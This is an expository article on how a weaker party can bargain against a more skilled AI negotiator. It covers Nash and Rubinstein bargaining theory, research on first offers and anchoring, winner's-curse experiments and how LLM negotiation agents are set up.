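# Bargaining from a weak position against a more capable AI negotiator

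## What makes one side of a negotiation weak

In a negotiation, parties who could gain from dealing with each other try to settle the terms. Economists have mostly studied how the parties divide the value a deal creates, while psychologists and business schools have looked more at what negotiators say and do. Both groups can now also study large language models, programs such as OpenAI's GPT-5 that read and write ordinary text and can make offers, argue for them and answer counteroffers. A person who bargains with such a program may know less, have less skill and need the deal more. These are separate disadvantages, as the sale of a used car can show.

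### A used-car sale

A woman is selling her car, and a dealer has made her a standing offer of $8,000. That offer is her outside option, which is what she gets if her talks with a private buyer fail. Negotiation teachers call it a BATNA, short for best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The private buyer has found an equally good car across town for $10,000, which is his outside option. Each outside option sets a reservation price, the worst price a party would accept before walking away. Hers is $8,000 and his is $10,000.

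Any price between the two leaves both of them better off than walking away. That range is the bargaining zone, and its width, $2,000, is the surplus, the total value the deal creates beyond both outside options. If they settle at $9,500, she gains $1,500 over the dealer's offer and he saves $500, so her share of the surplus is 75% and his is 25%. In general, if the seller's reservation price is s and the buyer's is b, a price p gives the seller (p − s)/(b − s) of the surplus and the buyer (b − p)/(b − s). *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) scores language models by these same fractions. If the dealer had offered $10,500, there would be no bargaining zone, and the sensible outcome would be no deal.

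### Outside options, information and skill

The buyer could be weak because his outside option is poor. If the car across town costs $12,000, he needs this sale more, and good bargaining only partly makes up for that. He could capture 60% of the enlarged surplus and still pay $9,600, which is more than he would have paid under an even split when his alternative cost $10,000.

He could also be weak because he knows too little. He does not know about the dealer's $8,000, so he may believe she would never go below $9,700 and feel relieved to pay that. Or he may not know that the gearbox is failing, which makes his own reservation price wrong. Economists call such a gap in knowledge an information asymmetry.

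A negotiator may also be weak because he bargains badly. With the same alternatives and the same facts as a better negotiator, he concedes too quickly or reveals how much he could pay. A second quote from another seller helps a buyer with a poor outside option, but it does much less for one who reveals his limit.

An AI counterpart's most likely advantage is skill, because anyone who uses the model gets it. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, a 2025 model, negotiated to buy a property from business-school students who were finishing a negotiation course. Only the price was negotiable. Across 68 completed sales, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average and the students 39.7%. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so part of the gap may come from that role. Still, the students had a semester of training, and newer models have since surpassed GPT-5.

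An AI negotiator will probably also have better information, at least when a company runs it and connects it to the company's sales records. But only the buyer knows his reservation price, unless he reveals it. Outside options belong to the person or firm that the software bargains for, and the same model could represent a retailer with thousands of other customers or a tenant with nowhere else to go. An AI negotiator probably improves these options only indirectly, by making it easy to talk to many counterparts at once.

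### Two theories of who gets what

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash set out a few conditions on the deal that two rational people should expect to reach. No other available deal may be better for both. If their positions are symmetric, the result must be too. Removing deals they would not have chosen anyway must not change the result. Nash proved that the only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. In the car sale, a price of $9,000 gives 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000, while $9,500 gives only 1,500 × 500 = 750,000. When money measures both sides' gains, each gets the same profit.

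This is usually applied with the Nash split, which gives each side the value of its outside option plus half the surplus. For the car, the price is $8,000 + $1,000 = $9,000. If the dealer raises its offer to $9,000, the surplus shrinks to $1,000 and the price rises to $9,500. Each extra dollar in the seller's outside option raises the price by fifty cents, even if she argues no better than before.

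Nash left out the haggling itself. The economist Ariel Rubinstein put it back in 1982, with a model in which two people divide a sum by taking turns. One proposes a division, the other accepts or rejects, and after a rejection they swap roles. Delay costs both of them something. A party's discount factor, written δ, is the fraction of a deal's value that remains after one round of delay, so a higher factor means a more patient party. If neither side can make a threat that it would not want to carry out, there is only one outcome, and the parties reach it in the first round. The first proposer's share is

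(1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2),

where δ1 belongs to the first proposer and δ2 to the responder. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, gives a short proof. The core of it is that the responder accepts any offer that matches what he could get by refusing and proposing himself one round later. Call the first proposer's share x, and call y the share that the responder would claim on his own turn. Then 1 − x = δ2y and, by the same reasoning, 1 − y = δ1x. Solving the two equations for x gives the formula.

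This example treats the $2,000 surplus from the car sale as the sum being divided, which is a simplification. The seller proposes first and has a discount factor of 0.9, while the buyer, who needs a car soon, has 0.8. The seller's share is 0.2/0.28, or about 71%, which makes the price about $9,429. The price would fall to $9,286 if the buyer proposed first, and to $9,053 if the seller proposed first but the buyer were as patient as she is, so patience affects the price more than the first move does here. A program does not get tired of haggling, but the firm using it may still lose money while the goods are unsold.

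The two theories differ on outside options. Suppose two equally patient people divide $100 and can exchange offers very quickly, so that each would get $50, and one of them could leave and collect $30 elsewhere. The Nash split gives that person 30 + 35 = $65. In the alternating-offers model the person still gets $50, because the other side knows that nobody would give up $50 to collect $30. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains that the alternative matters only when it is worth more than the party would get by staying. An alternative worth $60 would then bring exactly $60, not the $80 of the Nash split. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two predictions, and the alternating-offers prediction did well. The fifty-cents-on-the-dollar rule is therefore a useful rough guide, but it probably overestimates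 what a weak party will get if its alternative is too poor for anyone to take.

Neither theory accounts for eloquence, a well-chosen opening number or skill. Nash assumed that the bargainers were "equal in bargaining skill" and that each knew the other's preferences fully. In Rubinstein's model, only patience and the order of moves matter. The omission was deliberate. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues place the question of how to improve one's bargaining outside the theory's scope. Yet skill does seem to matter in real markets. In a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, cited by Bergemann and colleagues, patient buyers got lower prices, as Rubinstein's model would suggest, but experienced bargainers also captured more of the surplus. Only experiments and field data can therefore settle how much a weak party can gain or lose by technique.

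### First offers, agendas and the number of issues

Anchoring is the pull of a number stated early on later judgments, counteroffers and final terms. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 with a wheel of fortune. They asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who had just seen the wheel stop at 10 typically guessed 25%, and those who had seen it stop at 65 guessed 45%. In a negotiation the early number is usually the first offer, which is the first concrete number or package anyone proposes, even if someone else spoke first. If the seller opens at $11,000, the buyer may start to think of $9,800 as a good result, even though he knows $11,000 is above his limit. But an extreme opening can convince the other side that there is no bargaining zone.

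Agenda control is the power to decide who makes proposals, which issues the parties discuss, in what order and by what deadline. Its strongest form is the proposal right, which lets one party make an offer that the other must accept or reject. Binmore and colleagues note that in models where only one side makes offers, that side has all the bargaining power. If the seller could name a single final price and knew the buyer's limit was $10,000, she could ask $9,990, and a buyer who cared only about money would accept because refusing would lose him $10. Whoever builds the chat window where a customer deals with a company's software has some of this power before the conversation starts.

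So far the car sale has been single-issue bargaining, in which the parties discuss only the price and every dollar one gains, the other loses. In multi-issue bargaining they settle several terms and can trade one against another. Suppose the seller also has a set of winter tyres that she could sell for $50, and the buyer would otherwise pay $300 for a similar set. Adding the tyres to the deal raises the surplus from $2,000 to $2,250. With an even split, the price becomes $9,175 and each party is $125 better off than before. A party with poor outside options can gain in this way without out-bargaining the other side on price, by offering something the other side values more than it does.

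Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on a multi-issue case, a job offer with seven terms including salary, start date and location. Over 40 completed negotiations, the students captured 53.8% of the surplus, and the difference from GPT-5's share was small enough to be chance. The experiment cannot show that having more issues to trade protects people from a skilled machine, because the students had been coached on exactly this sort of negotiation just before the task.

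### How an AI negotiator works

An AI negotiator is a language model that makes and answers offers itself, inside a small program that runs the exchange. The program first tells the model which side it is on, what it is trading, its reservation price or outside option, and how to value the possible deals. The other side never sees these instructions. Bergemann and colleagues also include negotiating advice in them, such as to open aggressively, pace concessions and walk away when no acceptable deal seems likely. The program doesn't force the model to respect its reservation price, and the models in their tests occasionally accepted prices that violated it.

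In the system that Bergemann and colleagues built, the program gives the model the history of messages and offers before each turn. The model then writes reasoning hidden from its counterpart and picks up to three actions. It can propose a price, accept or reject one, send a message, look up past market prices, wait, or quit. The talks last at most ten rounds.

A negotiation also needs a rule for what counts as a deal. In free conversation, "$9,000" may be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market, so Bergemann and colleagues treat only formal offers as binding. Zhu and colleagues let the parties talk freely for six rounds and then record the agreed terms in a structured contract. Without a valid agreement, each side gets its outside option.

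*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses records of people who bargained with language models through a web page. The people played Rubinstein's bargaining game, in which they could attach a message to each proposal, and the instructions presented the cost of delay as "inflation".

Private instructions can change the result of a negotiation, so a model's share of the surplus never reflects the model alone. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports on 2,160 supply-chain negotiations with nine models, each of which was told the full rules of the game but not the best strategy. It cautions that the shares describe how the models behave under those instructions, not a built-in tendency.

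## Job candidates with poor outside options

A job candidate with no other good offer can name a salary or wait for the employer to name one. Business schools often advise going first, because an early number anchors the talks, but many practitioners advise waiting. In the experiments on this question, people bargained with other people or wrote down the offer they would make. The results suggest that making the first offer can help a weak party, but weak parties tend to open too low.

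### What a first offer is worth

In 2001 the psychologists Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler had people negotiate the sale of a pharmaceutical plant, and the side that made the first offer tended to get the better price. The other side could remove this advantage by concentrating on the ideal price they hoped to get.

Many similar experiments followed. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. First movers did better than second movers by a Hedges' g of 0.42, meaning that the average difference between the two groups was 0.42 times the typical spread of results within them. If agreed salaries for a job typically varied by $5,000 around their average, that would be worth about $2,100. Members of the team wrote in an article for the business school IMD that first movers come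 out ahead in roughly 60% of negotiations.

The true figure is probably lower, because journals tend to publish striking results over null ones. Petrowsky and colleagues tried several corrections for this bias. The two they treat as more reliable for such varied studies give estimates of −0.03 and 0.10, neither clearly different from zero. Simply going first may therefore help very little on average.

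The size of the first offer seems to matter more. Across the pooled studies, its correlation with the value of the final deal was 0.62 and stayed at 0.37 or above after correction. Part of this correlation may exist only because people in strong positions ask for more. But ambitious first offers also led to better deals than moderate ones when the experimenters chose the offers, although the corrections shrink that effect too. The correlation was 0.67 when the parties were only dividing a fixed sum and 0.42 when they had issues to trade or shared interests to discover.

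A high first offer could work without anchoring, since the other side may take it as a sign that the opener has good alternatives. De Haan and Linde (2022), in *Adversarial anchoring in bargaining*, separated the two explanations in an experiment with 462 participants and real money. A producer named one price, from 0 to 1,100 points, and a retailer could only accept or refuse it. Before naming it, the producer had to say whether the price would be above or below a certain number. A computer drew that number at random for some producers, and the retailer chose it for others.

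When the random number was 100 points higher, producers asked for about 22 points more. Numbers that retailers chose moved prices at least as much, even though producers knew that retailers wanted a low price. The retailers' numbers also had no measurable relation to what the goods were worth to them, so anchoring is the more likely explanation.

Yet the retailers earned no more when they could send a number than when they could not. The average asking price was 772 points with their numbers and 749 without, a difference that could be due to chance. De Haan and Linde suggest that the retailers did not realise how much they could gain by anchoring the producer. There were only about 30 producers in each version, so a modest gain could also have gone undetected. Still, even a party that cannot make the proposal can move the other side's offer by naming a number, provided the number is favourable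 to itself.

### Who chooses to open

People in weak positions usually let the other side make the first offer. In *Power, propensity to negotiate, and moving first in competitive interactions*, Magee, Galinsky and Gruenfeld (2007) found that negotiators with strong alternatives were more than three times as likely as those with none to say, without prompting, that they planned to make the first offer.

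Yossi Maaravi, Ben Heller and Aharon Levy found the same reluctance to make the first offer when they asked people to imagine a salary negotiation as either the candidate or the recruiter. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Power and Negotiation*, 13.2% of candidates with weak alternatives wanted to do so, compared with 31.3% of those with strong ones.

Everyday experience is a poor guide to whether making the first offer helps. If stronger parties make the first offer more often, people who go first will tend to get better deals even if going first has no effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by running experiments in which they assign who goes first.

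### A poor alternative as an anchor

Negotiation teachers tell people to find an alternative before they start negotiating. In *Anchors weigh more than power* (Schaerer, Swaab and Galinsky, 2015), 92% of 101 people said they would rather negotiate a job offer with an unattractive alternative than with none.

The same researchers then asked 185 people to imagine that they had won a job and had to name a salary. Everyone read that comparable jobs paid between $30,000 and $80,000, with an average of $60,000. Those with no other offer asked for $59,610 on average. Those with another offer of $40,000 felt more powerful but asked for $54,705, about $4,900 less. Those with another offer of $70,000 asked for $74,633.

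Schaerer and colleagues explain this as self-anchoring, or anchoring on one's own alternative. The $40,000 is the most salient number the candidate has, so she starts from it and adjusts too little. A candidate without an offer has only the market figures to start from. This result is hard to reconcile with either theory of bargaining in the previous section, because the candidate with the $40,000 offer could ask for the same salary as the other candidate and still have her offer to fall back on.

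The researchers ran two face-to-face bargaining experiments to see whether lower first offers led to worse deals. In the first, students sold a Starbucks mug that they knew cost €8.90 in the shop. Before each sale, the seller got a phone call from a man working with the experimenters who posed as another buyer. He either offered €1.50 or said he was not interested. On average, the sellers he turned down opened at €10.94 and sold for €7.79, while those with the €1.50 offer opened at €4.39 and sold for €3.73. Once the researchers accounted for the first offers, having the €1.50 offer made no clear difference to the price.

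In the second study, students playing an antique dealer sold a sugar bowl and were told to concentrate on either their alternatives or their target price. The table gives the averages, with the value of each alternative in brackets. Brucks's *Replication of Anchors Weigh More Than Power*, also in the table, is a separate replication with second-hand CDs that closely matched the original.

| Experiment | No alternative | Weak alternative | Strong alternative |
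|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, 185 people, first offer | $59,610 | $54,705 ($40,000) | $74,633 ($70,000) |
| Used CD, 288 people, first offer | $7.61 | $4.57 ($2) | $11.02 ($8) |
| Used CD, replication by Brucks, 143 people, first offer | $7.58 | $4.79 ($2) | $10.39 ($8) |
| Mug, 42 pairs, final price | €7.79 | €3.73 (€1.50) | not tested |
| Sugar bowl, seller thinking of alternatives, final price | €619 | €430 (€45) | €658 (€450) |
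| Sugar bowl, seller thinking of target, final price | €678 | €581 (€45) | €678 (€450) |

In the sugar bowl experiment, which had 139 pairs, thinking about the target raised the average price for sellers with a weak alternative from €430 to €581, closing most of the gap. Galinsky and Mussweiler had found that this defence works against another person's number, and here sellers used it against their own.

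These experiments favored bold sellers. Every seller had to make the first offer, so none could lose out by waiting for the buyer's. Every pair also reached a deal, which is unsurprising for the sugar bowl, since the buyers could pay up to €3,000 and the sellers were asking for several hundred. In a narrower bargaining zone, some of those first offers could have ended the talks. A weak alternative is still better than none because it pays something if the talks fail, but it is a mistake to use it to decide what to ask for.

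The advantage of having no alternative also shrank when the other side had a good one. In a final experiment, 379 people named a price for a used CD, and some of them learned what alternative the buyer had. When they knew nothing about the buyer, sellers with no alternative opened at $9.55 on average, and those with a $2 alternative opened at $4.99. When the buyer could get the CD elsewhere for $5, the averages were $5.36 and $4.10, a difference that could be due to chance. The lower prices make sense, because that buyer had no reason to pay more than $5.

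### Whether to open or wait

If weak parties open too low, they might do better to let the other side start, but the research seems to conflict on this. Brian Gunia, Galinsky and two colleagues reported in 2013 that the weaker side also gained an advantage from making the first offer, whether the parties negotiated one issue or several. Columbia Business School quotes Galinsky as saying that low-power negotiators could "overcome their lack of power by putting a first offer on the table."

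Maaravi, Heller and Levy (2023), in *Low Power, First Offers, and Reservation Prices*, came to a different conclusion. They asked candidates and recruiters with weak, medium and strong alternatives what first offer each would make and compared the answers, without running any negotiations. Suppose a candidate would open at $55,000 and the recruiter would have opened at $57,000. If the candidate goes first, she will almost certainly get no more than $55,000, whereas if she waits, she gets an offer of $57,000 and can still ask for more. So she should wait whenever the recruiter's first offer would be better for her than her own.

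Weak participants were in this position when the other side had a weak or medium alternative. When the other side had a strong alternative, weak participants did better by making the first offer themselves, because strong counterparts made aggressive first offers.

That exception probably explains much of the disagreement. Columbia Business School describes the low-power negotiators in the 2013 experiments as much weaker than their opponents, and Maaravi and his co-authors also recommend making the first offer in that case. An employer with hundreds of applicants will probably start low, so a candidate gains by naming a higher number first. An employer that badly needs to fill the post may offer more than an anxious candidate would ask for.

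Anxiety itself seems to affect opening offers. The first study in *Buyers, Maybe Moving Second Is Not That Bad After All* (Maaravi and Heller, 2021) involved 111 people and the sale of an old car. Buyers opened at $1,415 on average and sellers at $1,711, even though the buyers' only alternative was to collect the parts for $3,700. Maaravi and Heller had expected buyers with poor alternatives to open at worse prices than sellers would have offered them. The gap in the buyers' favor disappeared only among the more anxious participants.

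Their second study, with 171 people in Israel, used the sale of a factory. When both sides had weak alternatives, buyers and sellers opened at almost the same price, about 21.8 million shekels. A buyer in that position would do better to let the seller open, since he can then bargain down from 21.8 million instead of up from it. Buyers who knew that their alternative would cost 32 million opened almost 4 million higher than buyers who had no figure for it, which looks like self-anchoring by the buyers.

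Like the 2023 study, these two studies stopped at the first offer, so we can only infer that waiting would have led to a better final deal. The 2013 negotiations are stronger evidence for this, but they may apply mostly to a weak party facing a strong one.

Better preparation only partly solves the problem. In a second study, Maaravi and co-authors gave everyone a weak alternative and asked some participants to think about their target instead. The Harvard Program on Negotiation reports that these candidates asked for more, but would still have done better to wait for the employer's offer. Recruiters did not improve their offers. The sugar bowl sellers gained much more from the same advice, but they had to make the first offer, so the experiment did not test how they would have done by waiting.

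A candidate can write down a target based on market salaries before the talks start. If she makes the first offer, the target gives her a better starting point than her other job offer. If the employer goes first, the target helps keep the employer's number from anchoring her, which is why Galinsky recommends writing down a figure beforehand. Galinsky adds that going first works best for people who know what the deal is worth to both sides.

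### When a bold first offer ends the talks

An ambitious first offer can also drive the other side away. *Starting high and ending with nothing* (Schweinsberg, Ku and colleagues, 2012) reports two experiments in which extreme first offers offended people and caused some to walk away. Negotiators with low and high power were equally offended, but it was the low-power negotiators who walked away.

A job candidate with poor outside options usually has more to lose than the employer if the negotiation fails. The larger danger for her may be her own reaction to an insulting offer. If she hears a very low salary, she can still counter with her target and keep talking.

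Petrowsky and colleagues also found that negotiations failed more often after ambitious first offers, with an effect of 0.42, the same size as the uncorrected advantage of going first. That figure comes from only seven studies, all of single-issue negotiations. The team then ran two experiments with about 1,000 people in each. In one, buyers who could pay at most $25 million for a pharmaceutical plant received a first offer of $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Buyers who received higher offers bid more in reply, but they thought a deal was less likely and felt worse about the seller. Anger was one of the main reasons. An AI negotiator may not get angry, but it can still quit if instructed to.

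Older studies may have understated this risk. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* cites Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School, who points out that some researchers left failed negotiations out of their results. He adds that study participants may be keener to reach a deal than people in real negotiations.

In *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining*, Kagan, Hyndman and Qi (2026) counted how many negotiations failed. Their 290 participants played entrepreneurs and investors, and bargained over the investor's share of a startup. In the simplest version, one investor could put in 200 units of money, which made the startup worth 600 on average. The two sides had 90 seconds to agree. They could send offers but no messages, and either could make the first offer. If the talks failed, the investor kept the 200, while some entrepreneurs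 got nothing and others got 160.

Entrepreneurs with no outside option did better than the Nash split predicts. The deal creates 400 units beyond the investor's 200, so an even division would give the entrepreneur 200. These entrepreneurs averaged about 260 in the deals they closed. Those with an outside option of 160 averaged about 290, against a predicted 280. The outside option raised the entrepreneur's average by about 30 units, less than the predicted 80. Kagan and colleagues suggest that many pairs leaned towards splitting the ownership equally, which helps the weaker side.

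A second investor did not help as much as theory predicted. When each investor could supply only half the money, neither could replace the other, and entrepreneurs who signed with both kept about 35% of the company, compared with 43% when they dealt with one. The better outside option did not raise that share. When either investor could fund the whole startup, entrepreneurs did best when they signed with one and left the other out. More counterparts help a weak party most when one can replace another.

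Entrepreneurs who made more generous first offers were more likely to reach a deal but kept less of the company. Deals tended to land near the midpoint between the two sides' first offers. These averages allow a rough estimate of how much risk of no deal a bold first offer is worth. If the investor's first offer stays the same, an entrepreneur who asks for 10 percentage points more should get about 5 points more, or 30 units, in a deal.

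When the entrepreneur had one investor and no outside option, about 83% of negotiations succeeded. The bolder first offer is worthwhile only if at least 74% still succeed. With an outside option worth 160, about 78% succeeded, and the same first offer is worthwhile as long as the rate stays above about 63%. The success rate can therefore fall by about 9 percentage points without an outside option, and by about 15 with one, before the bolder offer stops being worthwhile.

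## Buyers who know less than the seller

Many buyers know less than the job candidates in the salary experiments, who all knew what comparable jobs paid. These buyers may be unsure what the goods are worth, what other customers pay or how low the seller would go, while the seller has a good idea. In experiments, buyers in this position bid too much for goods of uncertain quality, and people who name a price without knowing the market tend to pick a bad one. Hospitals that could look up other hospitals' prices saved money, mainly on products for which they had been paying the most.

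### The company-purchase problem

*The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations* (Samuelson and Bazerman, 1984) presents an exercise in which the buyer knows less than the seller. A firm wants to buy a smaller company that is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its current owners, with every value in that range equally likely. Thaler (1988) reprints a version in *The Winner's Curse* in which the value depends on the result of an oil exploration project. The owners will know the result before they answer, but the buyer must bid without knowing it. The buyer knows that the company will be worth 50% more under its management, whatever the value turns out to be. It makes a single bid, and the owners accept if the bid is at least what the company is worth to them.

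Some price always benefits both sides. For example, a company worth $40 a share to its owners is worth $60 to the buyer, so both gain from any price in between. Most people reason that the company is worth $50 a share on average to its owners and therefore $75 to them as buyers, so a bid of about $60 should leave both sides with a profit.

That reasoning leaves out what the buyer could infer from the owners' acceptance. They accept $60 only if the company is worth $60 a share or less to them. Such companies are worth an average of $30 a share to the owners and $45 to the buyer, so he loses an average of $15 a share when they accept. They accept 60% of the time, so his expected loss from the bid is $9 a share.

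Other bids lose money on average for the same reason. The owner accepts a bid of B dollars, up to 100, with probability B/100. The companies the buyer can get at that price are worth B/2 on average to their owners and 3B/4 to him, so he loses B/4 on an average purchase, and his expected loss is B²/400. His best bid is zero. A higher bid gets him some better companies, but he also pays more for all the worse ones he could have bought for less.

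When sellers know more than buyers about what their goods are worth, the sellers who accept a given price are the ones with the least valuable goods. Economists call this adverse selection. The buyer's loss is a form of the winner's curse, which three oil engineers described in 1971 after noticing that the company that wins an auction for drilling rights is often the one that overestimated how much oil was there.

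A low bid can still make money if the company is worth enough more to the buyer than to the owner. Samuelson and Bazerman also used a version in which the company is worth a flat $30 a share more to the buyer. Companies bought with a $30 bid are then worth an average of $15 a share to their owners and $45 to the buyer, who makes an average profit of $15 a share. Any bid below $60 makes money on average. When the buyer's advantage is a percentage, as in the original version, the company must be worth more than twice as much to the buyer as to the owner for any bid to make money on average.

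In the original version, every sale would create value, $25 a share on average, and a careful buyer gives all of it up by refusing to bid. With a bid of $60, the average purchase creates $15 of value a share, but the owners gain $30 and the buyer loses $15. Samuelson and Bazerman found that participants bid against their own interest, so more deals went through than if they had bid carefully.

### How people bid

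Samuelson and Bazerman gave the problem to 123 people with no money at stake and to 66 who could win or lose money. According to Thaler, more than 90% of each group made a positive bid, and most bids were between $50 and $75. The people playing for money bid only slightly less.

Practice helped very few buyers. Sheryl Weiner, Bazerman and John Carroll had 69 MBA students at Northwestern University play 20 rounds for money. After each round the students saw the company's true value and their own profit or loss. Five learned to bid a dollar or less, on average by the eighth round. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average bid rose towards the end. One reason may be that the feedback is confusing, since about a third of purchases make a profit.

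One explanation for overbidding is that buyers fail to put themselves in the seller's place. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) tested this by removing the seller. Its 388 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, saw 100 cards face down on a screen, with values from 0 to 99. They chose a bid and then a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, they paid the bid and received one and a half times that value. The best bid was again zero, but average bids ranged from 29 to 39 across versions of the experiment. These bids were lower than in the earlier studies, but people still lost money even with no seller to misjudge.

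Explanation and simpler practice both reduced the error. Among people who started with the 100 cards, 8% of bids were zero after short instructions and 26% after longer ones with more examples. Among those who had first played a game with only two card values, the figures were 21% and 40%. Charness and Levin then described the bids as lotteries, with the possible gains and losses written out, and about 80% of people chose correctly. People seem to have trouble working out in advance what will be true if their bid succeeds.

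Economists model this mistake formally with a "cursed" buyer, who understands that higher bids succeed more often but sees no link between success and value. He believes that a bid of B dollars has a B/100 chance of winning a company worth $75 on average, so he chooses B to maximise B(75 − B)/100. That gives a bid of $37.50, close to the averages in the card experiment. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) argues that buyers can make this kind of error without accurate beliefs about how sellers behave, which makes it a plausible description of someone facing an unfamiliar counterpart for the first time.

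The same mistake can make bids too low. Suppose the company is worth between $80 and $180 to its owners, and still 50% more to the buyer. The best bid is now $160, because even the worst company is worth $120 to the buyer. A cursed buyer bids only $137.50. He expects to get a company worth $195 to him on average, whatever he bids, and overlooks that a higher bid would also persuade owners of better companies to sell.

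Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, found that people bid better when the problem has two companies of known value instead of one of uncertain value. In one round, some participants bid for a single company that was equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its owner. Others faced two companies, one worth 20 and one worth 120, and had to offer the same price for each. The arithmetic is the same in both versions. A price of 20 buys only the cheap company, for a profit of 10, while a price of 120 loses 90 on the cheap one and gains 60 on the other. Yet over a series of such rounds, twice as many people consistently chose the best price when there were two companies.

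A used-car buyer could apply the idea by imagining that he makes the same offer to two owners, one whose gearbox is sound and one who knows that his is failing, and asking which of them would accept.

Experience in one market may not carry over to another. Thaler describes an experiment in which construction managers, who regularly bid for contracts, did no better than students in a laboratory auction. The researchers concluded that the managers relied on rules of thumb from their own trade, which did not apply in the laboratory.

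### Opening without knowing the price

The buyer in the company problem has to make an offer. In an ordinary negotiation he could wait for the seller to name a price, and an uninformed party often does better that way.

*When your anchor sinks your boat* (Maaravi and Levy, 2017) begins with a survey of 160 students at an Israeli college. Among first-year students, 64% preferred to let the other side make the first offer. Among second-year students, who had taken classes on anchoring and similar effects, 59% preferred to make it themselves. Maaravi and Levy then ran three experiments to test whether the untrained students' preference was sometimes right.

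In the first experiment, 130 Americans imagined the sale of a small duck sculpture to an antique shop. Only those playing the shop owner knew that the auction house Sotheby's valued the sculpture at $350,000 to $500,000. In the second, 62 Israelis imagined a business traveller in Namibia who wanted a taxi to wait for two hours. Only those playing the driver knew that waiting cost about $1.50 an hour. Participants in both experiments wrote down the first offer they would make. In the third, 43 pairs of students actually negotiated the taxi fare, and Maaravi and Levy chose at random who would make the first offer.

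| Experiment | When the uninformed side opens | When the informed side opens |
|---|---|---|
| Sculpture, first offer | $324 | $236,632 |
| Taxi, imagined, first offer | $25.40 | $4.86 |
| Taxi, negotiated, first offer | $45.07 | $14.02 |
| Taxi, negotiated, final price | $49.50 | $11.36 |

In each case, the uninformed side would have done better to let the other side make the first offer. The sculpture's owner would have asked for less than a seven-hundredth of what the shop was ready to offer. Travellers who negotiated the fare paid more than four times as much when they made the first offer as when the driver did. On average they paid more than they had first offered, so some drivers must have realised that they could ask for more.

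Maaravi and Levy explain that an informed party already has a reference point, so an uninformed party's offer does not influence it much. The informed party's own first offer stays near the market price, even when it could get more. Job candidates with a weak alternative anchor themselves in a similar way, but here the anchor is a known fare. The informed side would therefore also have done better to wait, and a driver who let the traveller make the first offer earned far more.

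These results probably overstate how much waiting helps in general, partly because the travellers happened to guess much too high. A traveller who expected a taxi to cost almost nothing would have opened low, and the driver would have corrected him. Some fares were also extreme. When the traveller opened, the standard deviation of the final price was $55, larger than the average price, so a few pairs may account for much of the gap.

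How well waiting works also depends on the informed side opening near the market price. Even the travellers who waited paid $11.36 for something that cost a local about $3. When Samuelson and Bazerman let informed owners name the price, the owners also did not take full advantage of what they knew. An AI negotiator instructed to open aggressively may show less restraint, so a buyer who waits should not treat its first price as a fair estimate.

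This helps explain why advice on first offers conflicts. According to Maaravi and Levy, research on the advantage of going first has dealt almost entirely with negotiations in which both sides know the market price. They predict that making the first offer is still an advantage when neither side knows the price, but that anyone unsure what the other side knows should let the other side go first. They say the experiments covered negotiators who knew the price but were unsure what the other side knew, and did not cover negotiations in which neither side knew the price.

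An uninformed party can ask questions before anyone names a price. Columbia Business School reports Galinsky's advice that a car seller should find out why the buyer wants this particular car. In his example, the buyer wanted it for parts that would have cost at least $2,000 separately and was willing to pay far more than the guidebook price, which the seller would not have learned by opening at that price.

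### First offers that give away too much

Someone who knows the market price can still do worse by revealing the wrong thing in a first offer. David Loschelder and colleagues showed this in *The first-mover disadvantage* (2014) with MBA students who had management experience. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When to Make the First Move*, the students negotiated in pairs over the sale of a pharmaceutical plant and had to agree on a price and a transfer date. In some pairs, the seller wanted a late transfer and the buyer wanted an early one. In others, both wanted a late transfer but did not know they agreed.

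Going first gave the usual advantage when the first offer covered only issues on which the two sides disagreed. But when the offer showed that the opener wanted the same outcome as the recipient on an issue, the opener earned less than the recipient. Recipients could see where the opener was flexible and used that to get concessions.

In the used-car sale, the seller might open at $9,700 and mention that she would like to keep the car until the end of the month. The buyer is abroad until then and doesn't want the car sooner, so he would wait without a discount. He doesn't tell her this, and she takes $300 off the price in exchange for his agreeing to wait.

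The second experiment also measured how selfish or cooperative the students were. Openers who revealed a shared preference still did worse, but the loss was smaller when the recipient was cooperative. The researchers advise people to limit a first offer to issues where the two sides' interests conflict, especially when the other side seems selfish. But an opener may not know which issues those are, which is a reason to ask before making an offer.

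*The Information-anchoring model of first-offers* (Loschelder et al., 2016) combines these findings. A first offer pulls the final price towards it, but it can also reveal information that the other side can use. Going first helps if the pull outweighs what the other side gains from that information.

A candidate who knows the salary range usually gains by going first with a figure near the top, because the employer learns little from hearing it. The traveller in Namibia who opens with $45 loses in two ways, because his offer pulls the price up and shows the driver that he has no idea what a taxi costs. If the driver named a price first, the traveller would learn something from it.

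A party that never reveals its priorities cannot use them to make trades, though. The seller with the spare winter tyres has to mention them before the buyer can value them. Revealing a priority is more useful when the two sides want different things, because each can give up what matters less to it. When they want the same thing, there is nothing to exchange, and the first to say so can get a worse deal. A cautious negotiator could ask which dates suit the other side before naming her own, or offer a concession only in return for one of theirs.

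### Looking up what others paid

A buyer who does not know the market can also try to learn it before negotiating. Grennan and Swanson (*Transparency and Negotiated Prices*, 2019) measured what this is worth to hospitals, which often pay different prices for identical supplies. Between 2009 and 2014, about 17% of US hospitals joined a price database run by the ECRI Institute, a non-profit research organisation. A hospital that logged in could see how much it would have saved in the past year at the average or lowest price other members paid.

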